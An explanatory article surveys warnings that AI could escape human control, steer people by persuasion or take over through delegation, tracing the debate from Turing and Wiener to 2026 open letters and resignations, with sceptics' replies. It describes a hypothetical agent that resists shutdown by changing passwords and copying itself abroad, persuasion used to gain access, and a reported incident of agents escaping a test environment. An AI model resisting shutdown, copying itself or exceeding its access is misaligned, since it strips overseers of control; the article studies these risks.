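# Expert warnings that AI could take control of human actions, and the sceptics' replies

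## What it means for AI to take control of human actions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which typically require human intelligence, such as writing a letter or planning a journey. Since the early 1950s, some scientists have warned that AI could escape human direction and end up deciding what people do. Since 2023, many of the people who build the most advanced systems have publicly joined them. Sceptics have several different reasons for doubting that this fear is well grounded. Part of the disagreement arises because "take control" can refer to at least three situations. Each would require different abilities from an AI, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

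### The systems in question

The warnings mostly concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that handle many kinds of task, rather than chess programs or spam filters. Engineers train such a system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The training procedure uses huge quantities of text, images and other data to adjust the system's internal numerical settings until its outputs score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that developers can neither fully predict nor fully control the resulting behaviour.

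Alignment is the effort to close that gap by making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without anyone intending harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned an aim that fitted its training but was not the one its trainers intended. In this debate, an AI's "goals" usually means something like the outcomes its behaviour tends towards, and the word need not imply an inner life. The same report defines even deception by a system's outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether any AI is conscious.

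An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools, with limited supervision. An agent asked about flights may book a ticket, where a chatbot would only answer, because the agent can open web pages, fill in forms and pass part of the work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier text-generating AI. Much of the recent concern is about agents because, unlike systems that only produce text, they don't need a person to carry out what they suggest.

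Two further terms describe possible future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all of them. Definitions of AGI vary. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical study of the sceptics' case by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), requires only that it perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. People could therefore agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on the definition used.

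### Three situations under one phrase

In the most dramatic scenario, AI systems act against people and nobody can stop them. For example, a small firm might give an AI agent the passwords to its bank account and website and tell it to keep orders coming in. When the owner later tries to switch it off, the agent has already changed the passwords and copied itself to a rented computer abroad. If the same thing happened in power grids, banks and armies, the result would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems override human decisions across society.

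The general term for this kind of failure is loss of control, but its definition is not settled. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it broadly as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. (The panel is a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.) Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, which excludes the many cases where somebody notices the problem and shuts the system down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus on whether control could ever be regained or how intelligent the system would have to be. Some authors had superintelligence in mind, while the computer scientist Stuart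 Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine". The least demanding definition is in a bill before the US Senate, which lists behaviour contrary to a system's instructions as one form of loss of control. Read literally, that would include a chatbot that fails to follow an instruction.

Stix and colleagues respond by grading loss of control by its outcome. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, and perhaps costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The grades are useful because the warnings move between them. An agent that deletes a company's files against orders is a real failure of control, but someone who cites it as a sign of coming extinction still has to explain how one would lead to the other.

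AI systems could also steer people by persuasion or deception. People would still be able to switch the systems off, but the systems would shape what they want to do. For example, a woman might ask an assistant every evening which news to believe, which doctor to see and whether to forgive her sister. If training has rewarded the assistant for keeping users in conversation, it might have drifted into giving advice that leaves her lonelier and more reliant on it, even though she makes each choice herself. In describing human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues distinguish "agency", the freedom and ability to act on one's choices, from "authenticity", having motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. The woman keeps most of her agency but loses some authenticity. Ordinary persuasion need not have that effect, since giving someone a good argument leaves their judgement intact.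 Steering of this sort can also make a takeover easier. Their report lists persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI escape control, because a system that can talk its operators into granting it access has less need to break in.

Delegation is the third route, and it requires no hostile act or trickery. People hand decisions to AI because it is convenient or cheap, and keep doing so until they can no longer take them back. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may be unable to cross her own city without it. A hospital that uses software to draw up its staff rota may find, after its last experienced planner retires, that nobody remembers how to do the job. The report calls this passive loss of control; other writers call it gradual disempowerment.

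There is some evidence for the small-scale version. The same report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to spot tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Both findings concern individuals, who could presumably relearn a skill or pay more attention. They don't show whether a whole society could delegate so much that it could not take back control. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their grading, citing its uncertain nature.

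### Misuse is a separate problem

In misuse, a person directs the AI to do harm. As Swoboda and colleagues recount, Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that software for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons when its users asked for them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described a less violent kind of misuse in *Yoshua Bengio*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. He said firms could use the technology to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power. AI might then limit what millions of people can do, but other people would be in control.

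Misuse and loss of control call for different safeguards. Against misuse, Casper and Mindermann list measures such as keeping weapons-related material out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Against loss of control, where the difficulty lies in the model rather than its user, they ask for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

The boundary between misuse and loss of control is sometimes unclear. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might deliberately build or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe machines should be free of it. This would begin as misuse and become loss of control once that person could no longer stop the system. Steering is similarly ambiguous. If a company tunes an assistant to recommend the company's own products, the company is doing the steering. The warning about AI applies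 when the influence serves an aim that no person chose.

### How bad is "existential"?

Philosophers usually define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. This definition includes a takeover that leaves everyone alive but permanently powerless. Swoboda and colleagues observe that people debating AI in public mostly use the term to mean extinction, and they propose restricting it to that meaning.

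They also document that both sides use their terms loosely. Bengio's 2023 article on catastrophic AI risk appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and thinks the focus on such dangers is misplaced, has likewise switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". This harms the discussion. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month would be a catastrophe, but it would not come close to ending humanity. Someone who thinks such an attack is likely and extinction is absurd can look like an ally or an opponent of those who warn, depending on which term the interviewer uses.

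### Four reasons for doubt

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI can escape control only if it has sufficient capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capability. By September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the main risk factors had occurred together in one real incident that summer, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

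Most sceptics deny one of these conditions. Some say that AI is not capable enough, and may never be. Others accept that it could become very capable but see no reason it would seek power. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless its makers put one in. A third group expects people and institutions to stay in charge, because people decide where to install AI and what it may access, and because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The rest object to the warnings more than to the forecast behind them, and say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms or serves the interests of those who spread it.

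An escape needs all three conditions, so sceptics need to refute only one to rebut that warning. This advantage is limited, because LeCun's argument does not apply to delegation, which does not require an AI that wants anything and might not require one much more capable than today's. The complaint about distraction and self-interest is also limited, because a warning can be self-serving and still be true.

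Few sceptics fit a single category. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the claim of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". In the same answer, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she doubted that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values and complained that the subject draws attention from more important things. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still worry about it. The researcher Timnit Gebru regards the existential warnings as a diversion and is among the industry's fiercest critics. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention on misinformation, biased outputs and the erosion of privacy, which she considers urgent.

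### Who counts as an expert

No one has observed an AI takeover, so no one is an expert on it as a seismologist is on earthquakes, but several groups have expertise on part of the question. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and where they fail, but have no special knowledge of how governments or markets would respond. Company heads see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not, and they have money and reputation at stake in what the public believes. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are practised at finding gaps in an argument, but that skill doesn't tell them whether its premises are true. Forecasters have a record of past predictions, though mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. Commentators and campaigners often know a good deal about the harm AI does now, and less about how the technology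 is likely to develop.

A count of signatures or a list of famous names therefore does little to settle the question. Technology executives, academics, politicians and philanthropists all signed the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their endorsements deserve different weight. Distinction within a single field does not settle the question either. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same body of work, but LeCun rejects the fears that the other two have voiced.

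Some apparently separate authorities overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so agreement among the three international documents is weaker evidence than agreement among three groups with no one in common. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers who assess the sceptics' arguments alongside Swoboda, works partly for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. These ties don't make their work wrong, and the safety report also drew on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly and can stay under human control.

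## How the warnings began and were first answered, 1951 to 2022

Writers of fiction feared the rule of machines before scientists did. The English author Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and might come to dominate people, and he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. Butler was only partly alarmed. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of such ideas, recounts that he thought the machines would probably take good care of their human servants, at least while they needed people to maintain and reproduce them. The scientists who took up the subject from 1951 repeatedly returned to Butler, but they had real computers to discuss and colleagues who disagreed with them.

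### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, delivered *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He argued that machines could come to think and would then soon surpass human abilities, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, much as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. It is hard to tell how literally he meant this. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes his manner as ironic but finds a serious point in the talk, and treats Butler's story as the image Turing chose for the future place of machines in society.

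No computer of 1951 could do anything alarming, so Turing's forecast rested on an idea about how machines would improve. He expected them to learn mainly from experience, as a child does. The proposal that launched artificial intelligence as a research field a few years later started from a different conjecture, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the proposal, had called Butler's chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic" in 1953. The difference between learning and description matters for control, because someone who has to describe a skill in full before a machine can have it will presumably understand the machine, while someone whose machine picks up the skill by itself may not.

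### Wiener and Samuel argue over a checkers program

That difference was central to the first proper exchange between a scientist who gave a warning and another who doubted it. The warning came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

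Wiener's counter-example was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). An ordinary game-playing program scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. The IBM program also stopped from time to time to review past games, and changed its weights to favour the factors that had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he might not have foreseen. Wiener concluded that such machines had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

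Wiener thought machines could escape human control through speed alone, even though he expected the human brain to keep its lead in the higher kinds of reasoning for a long time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, and by the time people understand what a fast machine is doing, it may have finished. An off switch is of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because his body does not tell him what position he is in.

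Wiener also worried about what people would tell machines to do. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned war from war games might win on points at the cost of the country, if the scoring rules left out what the country wanted. He recalled the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He wrote that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this problem alignment, and the coin-collecting AI of the safety report is a small modern example.

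Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

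This is a good answer to the fear of a rebellion, and LeCun makes much the same argument today. It is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example, because the factory has no will either, yet it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he allowed for subsidiary intentions, because a person who sets a goal doesn't necessarily foresee everything that would serve it. Later writers built on this point when they argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as staying switched on, are useful for very different final goals.

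Wiener's example has a weakness too. The program surprised Samuel within a game of checkers, where it could only choose the next move. A warning about machines that nobody can stop must also assume that people will connect learning machines to weapons or factories and leave them running without adequate checks. Wiener thought they probably would, at least in war, but the checkers program wasn't evidence that they would.

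### Who stays on top

Samuel kept arguing against the warnings for two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he gave his reasons at greater length to Gilbert Burck, who was surveying the young field for Fortune magazine. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel expected machines to become more capable. He thought that in about twenty years business people would discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He also expected programs to modify their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show the machines how, which would require a still deeper understanding of what they were doing, so human control would grow along with the machines' capability.

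Samuel admitted one exception. If someone imitated the brain with a network of artificial nerve cells whose connections strengthened with success, the machine could act independently of people. He thought a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Engineers have still not copied a brain, but today's AI systems descend from the simple learning networks of that period, such as the Perceptron that Burck describes. Samuel's guarantee depended on people understanding how a machine works before they build it, which has not happened with these systems.

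Others in the field made bolder predictions about capability and were often wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He stood by the forecast in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways by about 1994. Sceptics have since had good reason to discount the dates enthusiasts predict.

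Burck also discussed the fear that computers would tempt people into giving up important decisions, including moral ones. David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had argued in Science that a computer's neat, consistent answers encourage people to skip value judgements. A planner who lets a machine route a highway by its physical factors may forget to ask whether the road will be ugly. Military systems might react so quickly that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide. The idea that people could lose control by delegating decisions was thus in print by 1964. Wiener shared the worry. In his late book *God & Golem, Inc.* (passage reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019), he warned that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us.

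Burck thought the case one-sided. He wrote that it came from "supposition and extrapolation" and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He noted that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and he expected competition to punish any company that let a machine do its thinking. That holds while the machine's judgement is worse than a manager's. If it became better or much cheaper, competition would push firms to hand over more of their thinking. Burck partly recognised this, remarking that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, their judgements would be superior too.

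By 1981 Samuel had watched computers pass many of the limits people had once set for them. That year he drafted comments on an older essay in which Wiener had still been relaxed about automation, partly because Wiener thought computers far inferior to the brain in organisation and complexity. Samuel (1981) wrote that this gap had narrowed greatly, and he guessed that the new developments would have increased Wiener's fears. He nevertheless called those fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. Wiener had grown more worried as machines became more powerful, but Samuel's confidence barely changed. He believed that a machine has no purposes of its own and that more memory or speed would not give it any.

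The newsletter Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new technology, sides with Samuel. Its article *The Original AI Doomer* observes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true and that newspapers now treat his successors with the same respect. The comparison is partly fair, because Wiener's standing in the field did win his warning headlines. But he tied the danger to how capable machines became and gave no date for it, so the decades that followed could not refute his forecast or do much to confirm it.

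### Joy, and a small community

In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway process in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the harms AI could do to society, lists him after Turing and Wiener in a series of warnings that resumes in this century.

One of the loudest warnings came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar. He also drew a lesson from the physicists who built the atomic bomb, that a research programme can gain its own momentum and advance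 faster than the judgement of the people in it.

Kurzweil (2000) replied in print that October and, unlike Samuel, didn't dispute the forecast. He held that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He also remarked that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and had attracted so much attention because of who Joy was. The two men disagreed about what to do, but both offered little support for doubting that self-replicating robots were coming.

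Over the next decade a small community turned the worry into a subject of study. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. They worried mostly about superintelligence, a machine that did not exist and that few people working on AI claimed to be building. Their arguments about why such a machine might seek power became much more detailed, without more evidence from existing systems to support them.

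### 2014 and 2015

The subject became famous within about a year. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the events in order. In 2014 scientists and entrepreneurs created the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning body. That July Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and that October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, spoke out about the danger. The institute issued an open letter in January 2015, and Musk then donated $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

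Bostrom's book was long and philosophical, but it became a bestseller. In a line quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, he wrote that humans facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates was more measured, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017). He expected machines to do many useful jobs before they were superintelligent and thought the concern would become real a few decades after that.

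None of these three was an AI researcher, and celebrity alone might have produced a week of headlines. Because of the book, a reporter who followed up a remark by Musk found a detailed argument from an Oxford professor behind it. The letter added the names of many people who worked on AI. It said that research on making AI systems robust and beneficial was important and timely. A researcher could sign it without believing that machines would ever take over, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many feared that. Musk's donation had a more lasting effect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which credits Yudkowsky and above all Bostrom with bringing the concern into the mainstream media, reports that most of it had soon gone to 37 projects around the world.

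These warnings exasperated sceptics inside the field. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has yet set foot on Mars, and crowding there would build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Ng had good reason not to worry about the systems of 2015, which handled narrow tasks such as recognising speech or labelling pictures. But his analogy holds only if dangerous AI would also arrive slowly and visibly, and Wiener and Good had each given a reason to doubt that.

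After the technologist Ramez Naam listed AI researchers who were not worried, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied with a list of prominent ones who were. Sceptical writing became a small genre. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the objections, cites pieces such as *The Myth of AI* and *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. The lists could show that there were distinguished people on both sides, but not in what proportions, and in 2016 one sceptic tried to measure them.

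### The 2016 dispute over a poll

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with a long record of significant work in the field. Its single question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it.

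Eighty of them (41%) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", six (7.5%) chose the next 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never". In an article for MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, more than nine in ten respondents thought superintelligence would not arrive in the foreseeable future, if ever. He concluded that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

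Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that the poll had asked when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", though he was among the best-known people issuing warnings. Bostrom, whom Etzioni had set out to correct, thought that the experts in his own surveys underestimated the chance of a late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could have used the same figures for the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

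Their main point was that a distant danger is still a danger. Nobody, they argued, tells climate scientists to be quiet because the worst harm is more than 25 years away. Preparation may also take a long time, and Wiener's problem of giving a machine the right purpose was still unsolved after 56 years. They recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction that made it possible. Simon made the opposite mistake about chess, expecting a breakthrough too soon. Together, the two mistakes suggest that eminent people are poor at predicting when breakthroughs will come, which is a reason for caution about anyone's "horizon", near or far.

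Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about what the poll had measured. An answer of "more than 25 years" could mean 26 years or 500, and is compatible with any level of worry. Their own evidence on worry was less decisive than they made it sound. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Those two categories cover everything from a disappointing technology to the end of humanity. Dafoe was also not neutral, since Bostrom's institute, FHI, listed him as a research associate. The poll did give the sceptics some support, because a quarter of the senior researchers who answered thought that superintelligence would never come, in which case the danger from it would not arise.

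In reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data. His scepticism was about timing. He told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. As evidence, he pointed out that AI systems routinely failed the general science test for American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14), which a program from his own institute went on to pass in 2019.

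That same year LeCun, Russell and Bengio publicly debated Samuel's old question of whether a capable machine would have any drive to resist its makers. Etzioni continued to focus on timing. In 2020 he published a list of "canaries", achievements that would signal that human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of Turing's test of conversation. Few sceptics had said so specifically what would change their minds. The post objects that self-driving cars and AI doctors could not come into practical use until engineers had solved some limited safety problems, and that nobody knew whether those solutions would still work for far more capable systems. Etzioni thought it would be too late to wait until a machine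 passed the full Turing test.

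## How the warnings moved to the people building AI, 2023 to 2026

When Etzioni published his canaries in 2020, few of the prominent people warning about AI worked on the most capable systems. By 2026, chief executives and chief scientists at the leading AI companies were warning about it too. They had inside knowledge that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had lacked, but they also kept building the systems, so their audience had to judge how much of each warning to believe.

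### Two statements and a departure in 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Within days the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Bengio, Russell and Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree. Some critics thought the letter distracted from harm that AI was already doing. The demand was specific enough to check, and none of the leading companies met it.

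In May 2023 Hinton left Google, where he had worked for a decade, and said he regretted his life's work. According to Fortune (2026), he was then mainly concerned about malicious users and the loss of human control. By 2025 he was also arguing that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which he blamed on the economic system rather than the technology. His departure carried weight because he was criticising his own achievement and no longer had an employer to protect. His later argument about jobs carries less weight, since his expertise is in neural networks, not labour markets.

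The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It was a single sentence that ranked reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree with it. More than 350 researchers and executives signed, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

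The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and over the next two years governments held summits on AI at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. The companies carried on as before. The sentence their executives had signed described the danger more strongly than the March letter had, but it didn't restrict their work or explain how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. Later statements involved the same trade-off between asking for something definite and getting AI builders to sign.

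### Calls for a ban in 2025

The next two prominent warnings came mainly from outside the companies. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that engineers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot reliably give them the aims they want. They concluded that a superintelligence made this way would pursue its own aims and that people would not survive the result. They therefore wanted governments to agree to stop anyone from building one. Nobody could accuse them of advertising an AI product. But the conclusion in their title was absolute, so readers who doubted any step of the argument had reason to reject it as stated.

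On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. An accompanying paragraph of context listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction.

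The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 experts and public figures among the early signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety, and included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of both left and right. The Future of Life Institute emphasised that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, had both signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 sentence, did not sign this letter.

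Russell, who did, said in a comment quoted by The Daily Beast that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on the two conditions. The signatories did not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would measure public support, so the prohibition might last three years or for ever. This vagueness and the long list of concerns presumably helped to attract such different people, but they also mean that a signature doesn't show whether the person feared extinction, unemployment or the power of large companies.

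### The employees' letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the leading AI companies were using AI to do much of their research. On 13 July more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives warned about the economic consequences of advanced AI, in a statement that CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) summarises. A week later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

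An open letter from employees of frontier AI companies had 1,224 signatories when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

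They went to the government because of competition. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, even if every company would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard game theory puzzle in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Altman said on a podcast that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

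The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But they were a small minority of staff. One count on thezvi found 546 names from Anthropic (9.8% of its workforce), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%), using staff numbers from LinkedIn. These low percentages don't show that most staff disagreed, because many of the remaining employees may never have seen the letter or may work in sales. They do mean that the letter can't be taken as the view of the people who build AI as a whole.

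Signing was also safe for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies endorsed the letter. Soares called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected to its opening, where the signatories say that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commute. He also suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of hacking, while some signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity.

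Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous and approved of this, because it let people support preparation without agreeing about the danger. The signatories' individual comments support his reading, and they show what these researchers fear more clearly than the letter does. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", whereas his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was.

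### Coxon resigns, and Hubinger gives a number

On 6 September Pachocki wrote in a post that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily. Two days later a much less senior researcher attracted far more attention.

Jacob Coxon, then 27, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Common Dreams reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon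 denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that many executives spoke more mildly in the press than in private. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times said that people had read his announcement more than 90 million times.

Quitting a job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter that one's employer supports, but it is not much evidence that the forecast is correct. Coxon knew first-hand how quickly the models were improving. His most striking claim, however, was about what other people believed, and outsiders could not check that from his posts.

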